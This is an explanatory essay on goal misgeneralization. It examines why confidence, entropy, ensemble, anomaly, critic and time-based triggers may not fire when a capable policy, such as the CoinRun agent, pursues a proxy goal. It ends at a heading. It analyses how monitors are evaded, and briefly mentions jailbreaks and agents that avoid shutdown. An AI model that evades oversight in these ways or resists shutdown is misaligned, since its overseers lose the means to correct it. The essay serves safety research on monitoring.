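# Why a capable policy with the wrong goal may raise no uncertainty signal

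## Goal misgeneralization and the signals meant to interrupt a learned policy

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine learning system, in situations unlike those it trained on, keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers meant to teach. The usual example is a video-game agent that earned reward for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran past it to the right-hand end. Most work on the problem concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. This training produces a policy, a learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does.

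Designers expect their policies to meet unfamiliar situations, so a common precaution is to let a policy act alone while conditions look ordinary and interrupt it when they do not. Some argue that goal misgeneralization defeats this precaution because a policy can pursue the wrong goal confidently, in which case a safeguard triggered by novelty or uncertainty never fires. The usual reply is that a change that matters to the goal should leave some trace in the policy's internals or behaviour. Both claims are hard to assess while "novelty" and "uncertainty" stay vague, since engineers measure them in several ways that can give conflicting results.

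### A cheap policy with an interrupt

The safeguard has a trigger and a fallback. The trigger is a rule that interrupts the policy when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The fallback is what happens next, such as slow deliberation, a request for help or a stop.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) describes a two-stage safety monitor for drones and self-driving cars. A small language model converts a description of the current scene into a vector, and a fast detector compares it with stored vectors from earlier, uneventful operation. If none is similar enough, the detector raises an alarm. A large language model then assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, chooses an intervention, such as landing in a nearby field. The controller keeps several escape trajectories feasible for as long as the large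 model may take to respond. The fast detector ran 20 times a second on a small onboard computer, 357 times faster than querying GPT-4 over a network. The design has two stages because of this difference in speed, but its weakness is that the large model never examines a scene that the fast detector classifies as ordinary.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) generalize the arrangement in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. A "novice" policy has mastered the training tasks, and an "expert" performs well on the new ones. At every time step, a coordination rule uses the current state and information from inside the novice, such as its action probabilities, to choose which policy acts next. Each call on the expert reduces the reward by a fixed amount. The problem is hard because designers must settle the coordination rule before the expert or the new tasks are available, so they have to base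 any threshold on situations in which the novice does well.

Sinha and colleagues mention a case that shows why confidence can mislead. An electric air taxi may correctly estimate that it can land on a rooftop even though the rooftop is on fire. Its confidence is about whether it can carry out the landing, and is not evidence that anyone wants it to land there.

### Losing the skill and losing the goal

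In a capability failure, a policy loses its skills in a new situation and acts incompetently. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced one in *Goal Misgeneralization* by flipping an agent's visual input upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. In goal misgeneralization, the policy keeps its skills but pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended goal, which is what the training reward was meant to teach. The proxy goal earned the same reward in training but differs from the intended goal in other situations.

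Goal misgeneralization has two published definitions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, require that the policy earn low reward in the new environment and that its behaviour there be goal-directed. To define "goal-directed", they compare two explanations of an observed path. For the agent explanation, they compute how probable the path would be if the policy were pursuing each candidate reward function, then average the results using prior weights. For the device explanation, they do the same with fixed mechanical rules that have no goal. The policy counts as goal-directed if the agent explanation makes its paths more probable, on average, than the device explanation does.

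They checked this on a small grid. A policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere came out as an agent with probability 0.07, while a policy that walked reliably to the place where the goal used to be scored 0.9999. So did a policy that found the goal wherever it was. A test of coherent behaviour, then, catches the capability failure and passes the wrong-goal policy along with the sound one. Only the test reward separates those two, and a system in use often has no access to it. (The grid is tiny, and Langosco and colleagues concede that the computation becomes intractable in large environments.)

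Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by three conditions. In the new setting, the model must be capable of the intended goal, its behaviour must fail to fit that goal, and its behaviour must fit some other goal. "Capable" means that the model could be tuned to do the task well with little further training compared with learning it from scratch. They call this account of capability provisional, and they do not require that the network explicitly represent a goal.

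Suppose a policy walks competently to the corner of a maze, ignores the cheese, and could not learn to seek the cheese without being retrained more or less from scratch. Langosco and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. The difference matters when asking whether the network contains a trace of the intended goal. If quick tuning is enough to redirect the policy, the network probably already carries some of the information that the intended goal requires, and a monitor might be able to read it. Langosco and colleagues' definition does not require that quick tuning be enough, so we can't infer this from their definition alone.

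A distribution shift is any difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. It can expose a proxy goal only if it is goal-relevant, meaning that the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different actions after the shift. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this distinction. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. It is distinguishing, to degree C, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. The dangerous shift is from training with a tiny share α of distinguishing levels to deployment with a large share β of them.

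They then prove that if α is no larger than the margin by which training may miss the true optimum, some policy is near-optimal in training but, in deployment, pursues the proxy goal perfectly while losing more than β times C on the intended one. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on which goals the network learns most easily. The definition does not refer to how the new levels look, so moving a coin a few squares to the left may make the policy fail at the intended goal, even though a repainted wall that looks far less familiar may be harmless.

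*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a policy that plans using learned models of how the world changes and what earns reward. A better model of the world will probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the policy plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

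Langosco and colleagues trace the distinction to two texts from 2019. In June, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described an agent trained in mazes where every door happened to be red. Given blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might navigate reliably to either. In August, *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposed treating robustness as two quantities, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the intended objective. It argues that, for some systems, total confusion in a new situation may be preferable to competence at the wrong objective. This is directly relevant to triggers, because several of them measure confusion.

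### What a trigger can measure

The cheapest signals come from the policy's own output. At each step the policy assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, … to its available actions. A trigger on the *highest action probability* fires when

max pᵢ < c

for some threshold c. With c at 0.6, a policy that puts 0.97 on "right" and 0.01 on each of three other moves carries on, and one with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 hands over. *Entropy* uses the whole spread:

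H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and fires when H is high. With natural logarithms the first of those policies has an entropy of 0.17 and the other 1.28, against a maximum of 1.39 for four equally likely moves. There are close relatives. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, also test the raw score, or logit, from which the network computes each probability, and the probability of the action actually drawn. Danesh and colleagues add the margin between the two likeliest actions.

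All of these measure action uncertainty, meaning how evenly the policy spreads probability over its possible actions. This is easily confused with goal uncertainty, which is how evenly a learner spreads belief over the goals that fit its training. One can be high while the other is low. A policy may split its probability evenly at a junction where both corridors lead to the exit, even though nothing is wrong, while a policy fixed on the wrong exit puts nearly all its probability on one move.

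*Disagreement among an ensemble* requires several networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points. If network k predicts fₖ and the mean of the K predictions is f̄, the signal is their variance,

D = (1/K) Σ (fₖ − f̄)².

If five networks predict future rewards of 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10, the variance of their predictions is 0.4. If they predict 2, 5, 9, 9 and 10, the variance is 9.2, which is high enough to fire the trigger. The variance can reveal uncertainty about the goal only if the networks learned different goals. Five networks that learned the same proxy goal may agree closely.

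An *anomaly score* leaves the action aside and measures how unlike the training data an input or an internal state is. Deep SVDD, the detector that Trinh and colleagues use, trains a separate network φ to map ordinary observations into the tightest possible ball around a centre c. A new observation x then receives a score according to its distance from that centre,

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖,

so that a frame at distance 5 triggers an alarm if ordinary frames lie within 2. The input x can be the raw image, or it can be the activations in a late layer of the policy's own network. The choice matters a good deal, because a policy may have discarded a feature of the scene before that layer, and no detector can recover it from there. Sinha and colleagues use a simpler score, the negative of the highest cosine similarity between the current vector and any stored one.

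Error in *predicted reward* needs a forecast and an outcome. The plain version is

eₜ = |rₜ − r̂ₜ|,

the gap between the reward received at step t and the reward expected; an agent that expects +1 and gets −1 has an error of 2. Many reinforcement learning agents contain a critic, a part that predicts future reward, as distinct from the actor, which chooses actions. With a critic V the corresponding quantity is rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where sₜ is the state at step t and γ is a discount slightly below 1. This signal comes closest to the intended goal, since reward is what was supposed to define it. But it requires that reward be observable in use, and it usually registers a mistake only once the agent has made it.

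The crudest signal is *elapsed time*, which fires when the time t exceeds a limit T. If nearly all training episodes end within 80 steps, an agent still running at step 81 has probably missed something. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) uses time in a subtler way. Its robot monitor, Sentinel, has a fast check that compares the policy's successive plans and fires when they keep changing. The paper acknowledges that this check misses a policy that confidently commits to the wrong plan. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, which receives video of the robot, the time elapsed, the time limit and a description of the task, and judges whether the robot is making progress. The description matters most because it supplies the intended goal from outside the policy. This second check is slower, with GPT-4o taking 14 seconds on average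 to answer.

### Where the threshold comes from

Each of these signals needs a threshold before it can be used. Trinh and colleagues set the threshold by the standard procedure, which is to run the trained agent in its training environment, record the signal at every step, and take a percentile of those values. With a threshold at the 20th percentile of the highest action probability, the agent asks for help on about a fifth of training steps, by construction.

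However, a low trigger rate per step can still mean a high rate per run. If steps were independent, a trigger that fired on 5% of ordinary steps would interrupt more than 99% of ordinary 100-step runs. The true figure is lower because neighbouring steps resemble each other. Robotics researchers now tend to calibrate on whole runs instead. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) takes the maximum score from each calibration run and sets the threshold at the 0.9 quantile of those maxima. Agia and colleagues use the cumulative score at the end of each successful run, and prove that a threshold at the 1 − δ quantile keeps the chance of a false alarm during a new successful run at or below δ. The proof relies on conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives error bounds from held-out examples without assuming a particular distribution. *Can We Detect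 Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) obtains the same kind of control over false alarms with a threshold that varies during the run.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) both state that these bounds require the new run to be an independent draw from the same distribution as the calibration runs, and that they cover only successful runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) treats even its false alarm level as approximate, because it omits a correction for the finite number of calibration runs. Under a distribution shift, new runs no longer come from the calibration distribution, so the bounds no longer apply.

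Calibrating the threshold on training scores controls the false alarm rate but not the detection rate. Let F be the distribution of the score in training and G its distribution while the policy is failing. A threshold at the 95th percentile of F gives a false alarm rate of 5% whatever F looks like. The detection rate is the share of G above the threshold, and the calibration doesn't use G. If failure raises the scores, detection may be excellent. If G equals F, the trigger fires on 5% of failing steps, the same rate as flagging 5% of steps at random. If the policy is more confident while failing than it was in training, the detection rate drops below 5%.

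The case where G equals F is plausible. When Trinh and colleagues moved their agent to levels with a displaced coin, a threshold at the pth percentile still produced help requests on very nearly p% of steps. The overall rate did not reveal the change, although the requests could still have clustered at particular moments. This is also why any trigger needs comparison with random interruption at the same rate. Danesh and colleagues tested 19 environments and found that asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several.

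Goal misgeneralization adds a difficulty because the threshold is calibrated on successful runs, and a policy that pursues the proxy goal succeeds in training. Those runs include the policy moving confidently to the right-hand end of the level, so this behavior falls within the threshold's normal range.

The timing of an alarm needs its own measure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* defines detection time as the first flagged step of a failed run divided by one less than the number of steps in the longest run, averaged over the failures that the detector caught. It warns that a detector which flags every run instantly can score well on this measure and still be useless. For a policy with the wrong goal, the key moment is when the intended and proxy goals first call for different actions. An alarm then gives the fallback a chance to prevent the failure,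 whereas an alarm after the coin is out of reach mostly just records it. The argument can be checked against eight cases, from a toy grid to current language models, by asking which signal fired in each, which did not, and whether the alarm came in time.

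## The argument on a small grid: a policy that learned one of two goals

The argument that goal misgeneralization gets past a trigger has four premises:

1. In training, the intended goal and the proxy goal fit the reward equally well.
2. The learner settles on one of them, the proxy.
3. The trigger depends only on that learner's confidence in its actions.
4. The learner's skill carries over to the new situation, so its confidence does too.

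If all four hold, a goal-relevant shift changes which actions are right but not the quantity the trigger monitors. The policy goes the wrong way, and the fallback never runs.

Premise 4 makes two claims and infers the second from the first, and that inference needs some support. Suppose an agent in a long corridor draws each move at random from its action probabilities. With a probability of 0.98 on the correct direction, it gains 0.96 cells per move on average and covers ten cells in ten or eleven moves. With a probability of 0.6, it gains 0.2 cells per move and needs about fifty moves. An agent that draws its moves at random therefore has to be confident to be quick. But skill doesn't imply confidence in an agent that always takes its most likely move, because that agent would cover the ten cells in ten moves even with a probability of 0.51 on the correct direction at every step.

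### A corridor with the fruit behind the agent

An invented example puts numbers on the argument. A corridor has nine cells, and an agent can move left or right. In every training episode the fruit is in cell 9, the agent starts somewhere to the left of it, and reaching the fruit earns the reward. "Go right" and "go to the fruit" then require the same move in every training state. Suppose the policy has learned "go right" and chooses right with probability 0.98 wherever it stands. With two moves and base-2 logarithms, entropy runs from 0 to 1 bit, and here it is

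H = −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.03 + 0.11 = 0.14 bits.

The designers set the threshold at 0.3 bits, about twice the training value.

In use, the agent starts in cell 5 and the fruit is in cell 2. The policy still chooses right with probability 0.98, so the entropy is still 0.14 bits and the trigger does not fire as the agent walks away from the fruit to the empty end of the corridor. If the agent had lost its skill and chosen left or right with equal probability, the entropy would have been 1 bit, and the trigger would have fired at the same threshold before the first move.

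An ensemble does no better than a single policy if its members share the same mistake. Five policies that learned "go right" each assign probability 0.98 to moving right, so the variance of their outputs is zero. If one of the five had learned "go to the fruit" and assigned 0.02 to moving right, the average probability would drop to 0.79, with an entropy of 0.75 bits, enough to trigger the alarm. The value of an ensemble depends on how often separate training runs produce different goals. If each run had an independent 10% chance of learning the fruit goal, all five would learn "go right" 59% of the time. With a 1% chance, they would all learn it 95% of the time.

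Langosco and colleagues found that their agents' wrong-goal behaviour was consistent across several random seeds, the numbers that set a network's starting weights and the other random elements of training. This suggests that retraining the same network on the same levels is unlikely to produce different goals. The retrained networks could still disagree at particular moments, and an ensemble might detect that.

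### What changes if the learner keeps both goals

The argument so far assumes premise 2, which doesn't hold for a learner that hasn't settled on one goal. Such a learner assigns some probability to each goal and acts on a weighted average of two policies. In the new corridor, the "go right" policy moves right with probability 0.98, and the "go to the fruit" policy moves right with probability 0.02.

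| Belief in "go right" | Belief in "go to the fruit" | Probability of moving right | Entropy (bits) | Alarm at 0.3 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | yes |
| 90% | 10% | 0.88 | 0.52 | yes |
| 99% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.19 | no |
| 100% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.14 | no |

The alarm triggers whenever the learner still assigns the fruit goal a probability above about 3.5%. In the training corridor, both policies assign a probability of 0.98 to moving right, so their average has an entropy of 0.14 bits regardless of the weights. The alarm therefore never triggers during training. It triggers as soon as the two goals require different moves, before the agent has taken a step, which is the earliest an alarm would be useful.

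The trigger fails in the 99/1 row partly because of what it measures. The entropy of an average of policies is the average entropy of the individual policies plus an amount that comes from their disagreement. At 50/50, the policies' own randomness contributes 0.14 of the 1.00 bit and disagreement contributes 0.86. At 99/1, disagreement contributes only 0.05 bits, too little to push the total past the 0.3-bit threshold. Disagreement is exactly zero in the training corridor, so a trigger that measured only disagreement could use a much lower threshold and would detect even the 99/1 learner. Real networks never agree exactly, so a real threshold could not be so close to zero.

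The training data doesn't affect the relative weights of the two goals. Under Bayes' rule, evidence shifts belief from one hypothesis to another only if the evidence is more likely under one of them. Both goals predict the same rewards in every training episode, so a million more episodes with the fruit in cell 9 wouldn't change the ratio of beliefs. If a Bayesian learner ends training 99% sure of "go right", it must have started with 99 times as much belief in "go right" as in the other goal. A single episode with the fruit somewhere else could reverse that ratio.

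Keeping both goals is also not enough. A learner with beliefs of 51% and 49% might act only on the likelier goal. It would then move right with probability 0.98, and the trigger would register 0.14 bits despite almost complete uncertainty about the goal. The quantity that the trigger measures has to reflect that uncertainty. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) achieve this with an agent that yields to a mentor when a very bad outcome it can't rule out lowers its expected value enough.

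### Competence on the grid

Premise 4 implies that a policy with the wrong goal can look just like one that is working. The grid test by Langosco and colleagues supports this, because it rated a wrong-goal policy just as goal-directed as a robust one. The way they built the test shows why.

The grid measured 20 cells by 20. For an ordinary path, the researchers chose a random starting cell and took the shortest route to a fixed goal cell. They generated wrong-goal paths the same way but designated another random cell as the intended goal. Both kinds of path therefore come from one policy, and the movements alone don't distinguish them. A robust path took the shortest route to the randomly placed goal. A capability-failure path moved at random for 50 steps, unless it crossed the route the policy had memorized, in which case it followed that route to the end.

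Under the agent explanation, the walker is heading for some cell on the grid but makes some of its moves at random. The calculation averages over every rate of random moves from 0 to 1. Under the device explanation, a fixed table picks each move from the kind of cell directly ahead: empty, wall, start or goal. Langosco and colleagues report the results as negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better fit. The wrong-goal paths scored 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. The robust paths scored 10.5 and 30.5. The wandering paths scored 72 and 69, so neither explanation fitted them well, though the device explanation fitted slightly better.

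The researchers scripted all of these paths, although they modelled the wrong-goal ones on maze agents they had trained. The test therefore shows that their definition sorts clear cases correctly, but it can't show whether a trained network stays confident when the goal moves, because no network chose the paths and the test uses no action probabilities. To justify the inference in premise 4, someone has to measure those probabilities in a real agent.

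Better planning may make the problem worse, as Ngo and colleagues warn for policies with a biased reward model. One of their examples of a planning agent is PlaNet, from 2018, which learns one model of how states follow from actions and another of which states earn reward. PlaNet generates many action sequences, predicts with the first model where each would lead, scores the results with the second, and refines its plan. If such a planner were in the corridor with a reward model that gives the right-hand end the highest score, more practice at moving might raise its probability of going right from 0.98 to 0.999. Its entropy would then fall from 0.14 to 0.01 bits, further below the threshold. An alarm based on errors in the movement model would also be less likely to go off, because the planner predicts its own movements correctly and the error is all in the reward model.

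*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a forum post, argues against relying on further training to correct the reward model too. General capabilities lower the loss, the error that training minimizes, but alignment generally does not. In the corridor, moving more efficiently lowers the loss in every episode, while preferring the fruit to the right-hand end never lowers it.

Premise 4 is disputed. The forum thread *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution* opens with alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that a network trained by gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps that reduce its loss) can behave intelligently only by using parts that were active in training. The thread then conjectures that if an agent is too far from its training situations to be aligned, it will not act intelligently there either.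 If that were true, every goal failure would also be a capability failure, and the agent's confusion would reveal it.

One reply in the thread accepts that the useful machinery must have run during training, but argues that it need not serve the same goal elsewhere. The corridor agent is an example, since its ability to walk right was active in every training episode. Another reply points out that a model relies on many abstractions, and that those behind its good conduct may fail before those behind its skills. The coin and maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained are counterexamples to the conjecture as a general rule. It may still be true of shifts so extreme that every skill fails, but existing triggers handle those shifts best.

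### Equal fit and the "grue" puzzle

Premises 1 and 2 raise an old question in philosophy about how a learner should choose between hypotheses that fit all the evidence. Nelson Goodman's version uses an invented colour word, "grue". *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) defines an object as grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future time, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald observed so far has been green, which supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses disagree about the colour of emeralds that nobody observes until after that time.

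Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, apply the puzzle to safe behaviour. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding in use. They define "saferous" as safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Because E holds during training, engineers who train a system on safe responses also train it on saferous ones. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to disregard its safety training, can be seen as introducing such an E. The corridor has the same structure, with "the fruit is at the right-hand end" as E. The learned goal amounts to approaching the fruit while E holds and ignoring it otherwise.

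A small calculation in the same paper shows that many functions can fit the same data but give different answers for a new input. A learner must find a function that takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion functions agree with those three observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0. The obvious rule, f(x) = x, gives 0. The rule x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taking the remainder after division by 19, fits just as well and gives 9. Experience with earlier problems does not help, because the same count applies to whole sequences of problems. A learner that beats chance must therefore start with an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some hypotheses over others before it has seen any data.

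A learner with no bias would give each of the 19 answers a probability of 1/19, for the maximum entropy of 4.25 bits. It would be useless, but its uncertainty would set off the trigger in every new situation. Whenever a learner is confident outside its training data, that confidence comes at least partly from its bias, which also determines whether it learns the proxy goal.

Some arguments for AI risk nonetheless assume that goals that fit the training equally well are equally likely to be learned. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this assumption in a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about an agent that can shut itself down in an unfamiliar state. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in training. Suppose one of these functions favours shutdown in the new state. Swapping its reward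 for being shut down with its reward for some state to which the agent can keep returning produces another function that fits the training equally well. If the agent gives enough weight to distant rewards, this second function favours staying on. More such states allow more swaps, so the probability that the agent chooses shutdown approaches zero as the number of such states grows.

Thorstad replies that leading AI models learn general features of situations, as people do. Someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time will almost certainly not steal it, because earlier experience has taught them about theft. They could also kill the snake or use it to scare children, but a longer list of bad options does not make them much less likely to walk away. Thorstad argues that a model that would not steal a garden snake is similarly unlikely to steal an albino one, though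 he accepts that models perform imperfectly in unfamiliar situations.

This reply denies the step from premise 1 to premise 2. It defeats the argument from counting, but goal misgeneralization doesn't depend on counting. It needs only a bias that happens to favour the proxy. Langosco and colleagues explain it by such a bias. They expect networks to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because the proxies use simpler features or because they provide more frequent reward. In one experiment they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Although colour and shape had fitted the reward equally well in training, the agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time, a preference nobody had chosen.

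The disagreement therefore depends on which hypothesis the bias favours, and that varies from case to case. "Saferous" needs an extra clause about E, so a bias towards simple hypotheses favours "safe". In the corridor, the same bias favours the proxy, because "go right" doesn't mention fruit. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that simplicity has no absolute measure and should be replaced by accessibility. A hypothesis is more accessible if a shorter program can produce it from the information the learner already has. On this view, Thorstad's reply is strong for language models, whose training text contains a lot about theft and ownership, but weak for an agent that has only experienced corridors with fruit at one end.

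Some image classifiers distinguish water birds from land birds by the water in the background. Ebtekar and colleagues also argue that if an ideal predictor with the same information would make the same mistake, the learning algorithm is not at fault, and the designers should supply the missing information. By that standard, "go right" may be a reasonable conclusion from the corridor data.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) formalizes the reply to premise 2 for a system that only makes predictions, and whose training never rewards it for what happens when those predictions are used. The paper groups all possible predictors into bands with similar loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the factor by which training can increase that share. Under the theorem's conditions, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor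 is at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in ten thousand.

The paper notes that a dangerous predictor would have to make many mutually consistent false judgments of safety, which suggests that such predictors are rare. This reasoning gives little reassurance in the corridor, where policies that go right are common among those with near-perfect training scores. R is therefore large, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

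### Stopping when the surroundings look unfamiliar

Premise 3 is the easiest to deny, because designers decide what a trigger measures. A contributor to the forum thread proposes ignoring the policy's confidence and checking its surroundings with an autoencoder. This is a network that compresses each input into a short code, then tries to reconstruct the input from that code. After training on ordinary scenes, it reconstructs similar ones well. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, the machine shuts down in a controlled way.

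In the contributor's example, a humanoid robot in a factory drops a part and opens an emergency exit while trying to retrieve the part. The daylight, sky and buildings outside do not compress into anything like a factory scene, so a simpler controller takes over and stops the robot, even if the robot was entirely confident.

Another contributor objects that this requires a reliable way to detect "off-distribution" situations, and doubts that the concept is even the right one. Suppose a new machine with its own AI is installed on the factory floor. The robot never trained alongside other AI systems, so its goal might misgeneralize, but the machine may look enough like the other equipment for an autoencoder to compress it easily. An autoencoder can also reconstruct a scene accurately while encoding it as a kind of situation that people would consider quite different.

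Each frame of the corridor can be treated as a row of nine cells. Moving the fruit from cell 9 to cell 2 changes two of them. An autoencoder that has learned that the fruit is always in cell 9 will draw it there and get two cells wrong, while one that has learned to copy objects wherever they appear will get none wrong. Repainting the floor would change all nine cells without affecting the task. With a threshold that tolerates three wrong cells, the detector would stop the agent when the floor is repainted but not when the agent walks away from the fruit. A tighter threshold might detect that the fruit has moved, but only with the first kind of autoencoder. Training does not determine which kind the designers get, so the detector has a grue problem too.

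The first contributor then suggests checking the system's predictions. The system forecasts the next several frames, including the effects of its own actions, and compares them with what its sensors record. If the accumulated error is unusually high compared with the error in simulation, the system stops. Engineers can add the surprising episodes to the training set, preferably with a human approving each update. This would catch many changes that the autoencoder misses, such as a new machine that looks ordinary but moves unexpectedly.

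An alarm based on the forecaster's errors would probably come late. If the forecaster has learned that objects stay where they are, its predictions hold as the agent walks from cell 5 to cell 9. Every training episode ended at cell 9 with a reward, but now nothing happens there, so the forecaster makes its first large error only after the agent has taken four steps in the wrong direction and is seven cells from the fruit. A late alarm would still be useful in this corridor, because the agent can walk back, but it would be much less useful where the agent cannot return.

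## The agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It belongs to Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games that generate new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 such levels. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the episode. The coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

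For the test, they put the coin at a random spot that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end wall, hitting the coin only occasionally. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about the project, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) ran another team's published CoinRun model in the altered levels and saw the same behavior, so the result doesn't depend on one training run.

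These runs came from trained networks, unlike the scripted paths on the small grid, so they support the claim that skill can carry over while the goal does not. They don't establish that confidence carries over too, because Langosco and colleagues report no action probabilities. Later researchers measured these probabilities in a coin agent that could ask a mentor for help. Langosco and colleagues did look unusually closely at the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward.

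### A coin the agent cannot see

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. To get a baseline for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often the agent would have collected an invisible coin.

The real agent missed the coin and ran to the end less often than this baseline, even when every training level had the coin at the end. So seeing a displaced coin affected the agent's behaviour. It may have drawn the agent towards the coin in some runs. It may also have caused the agent to die or get stuck before reaching the wall in some runs, which would lower the figure too. The researchers counted deaths and stalls only on the training levels, so their comparison can't separate the two effects.

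Either way, this somewhat supports the usual reply to the argument, that a change that matters to the goal will show up in behaviour. But here it shows up as a difference between two rates, which takes many runs to detect. A trigger has to work within a single run, and a run in which the agent jumps over the coin without slowing down may look just like an ordinary one.

### The critic as an alarm

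The agent's network processes the image through one set of layers, which feeds two outputs, the actor and the critic. Both use only the current frame. The actor doesn't use the critic's output to choose an action, so its choices can in principle diverge from the critic's value estimates.

That makes the critic a promising place to look for a warning signal. If it had learned to predict reward from the coin, its estimate should rise as the agent approached the coin and fall as the agent ran past, perhaps early enough for a fallback to turn the agent round.

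Langosco and colleagues checked this with 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. An alarm triggered by a drop in the estimate would therefore not go off when the agent passed the coin.

An alarm on low estimates would do no better. The training discount was 0.999 per step, so a guaranteed reward 35 steps away is worth about 97% of the same reward now. Discounting therefore explains only a small part of the rise in the estimates towards the end of the level. The rest presumably reflects the falling risk of dying on the way, so a low estimate would mostly indicate danger ahead.

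The critic's prediction error looks like a better candidate, since the agent reaches the wall and the expected reward never arrives. The arithmetic is discouraging, however. Suppose the critic predicts 10 points for a frame that shows the end wall. The agent gets nothing, and the next frame shows the same wall, for which the critic again predicts 10. The error is

0 + 0.999 × 10 − 10 = −0.01.

In training, the agent would have collected 10 points at this moment and the episode would have ended, so the error would have been zero. The two errors differ by a hundredth of a point. As long as the picture stays the same, the critic can keep predicting an imminent reward for the rest of the episode without making a large one-step error. A time limit would detect the agent standing at the wall, but only after it had passed the coin.

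### What the network registers about the coin

A critic whose output ignores the coin could still have information about the coin in its earlier layers. In the 2021 post, jbkjr and Langosco looked for this information with tools from *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 article by Jacob Hilton and others. That article examined a CoinRun agent on ordinary levels, where the critic seemed to attach positive value to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the tools to levels with a displaced coin, the positive value had generally disappeared.

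The network's features also changed. On ordinary levels, one feature appeared to detect coins. On the altered levels, several features responded to coins, and some of these also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. The post calls these results somewhat inconclusive and suggests that the way the network detects coins depends on their surroundings. It also follows the critic's estimate through one episode and finds it plausible, though not certain, that the estimate reacts to the coin. The estimate reacted far more strongly to the approaching wall.

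Hilton agreed in the comments that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he had several reservations about the evidence from inside the network. The published model was trained on the original CoinRun, whereas the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks some grey squares in the top left of the picture. The images were therefore unfamiliar to the model for a reason unrelated to the coin.

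He also pointed out that the analysis used the altered levels both to select the most important directions in the network's activations and to measure how much value each carried. A direction for coins might still exist and carry some value, but too little to be selected. The example images for a feature are the most extreme ones available, so nearly all of them may contain coins even if coins contribute little to the feature. In his own work, every example for one feature showed buzzsaws, although the feature often responded to plain platforms.

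If the coin contributes less to the critic's estimate in the new levels, the early layers may be responding to it less, or the later layers may be giving that response less weight. Hilton guessed that both were happening. The difference matters for monitoring because a probe (a small classifier trained on the network's activations) could detect a displaced coin from the early layers only if they still respond to it.

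The comparison of 950 images avoids the selection problem because it uses the critic's output directly. But it is an average, so it would not show the coin's effect if the coin raised the estimate in some scenes and lowered it in others. Langosco and colleagues also mapped which pixels most affect the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they concede that the coin may still matter somewhat. There is good evidence that the critic's output would have failed as an alarm, but much weaker evidence that the network had stopped detecting the coin.

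### When the actor and the critic disagree

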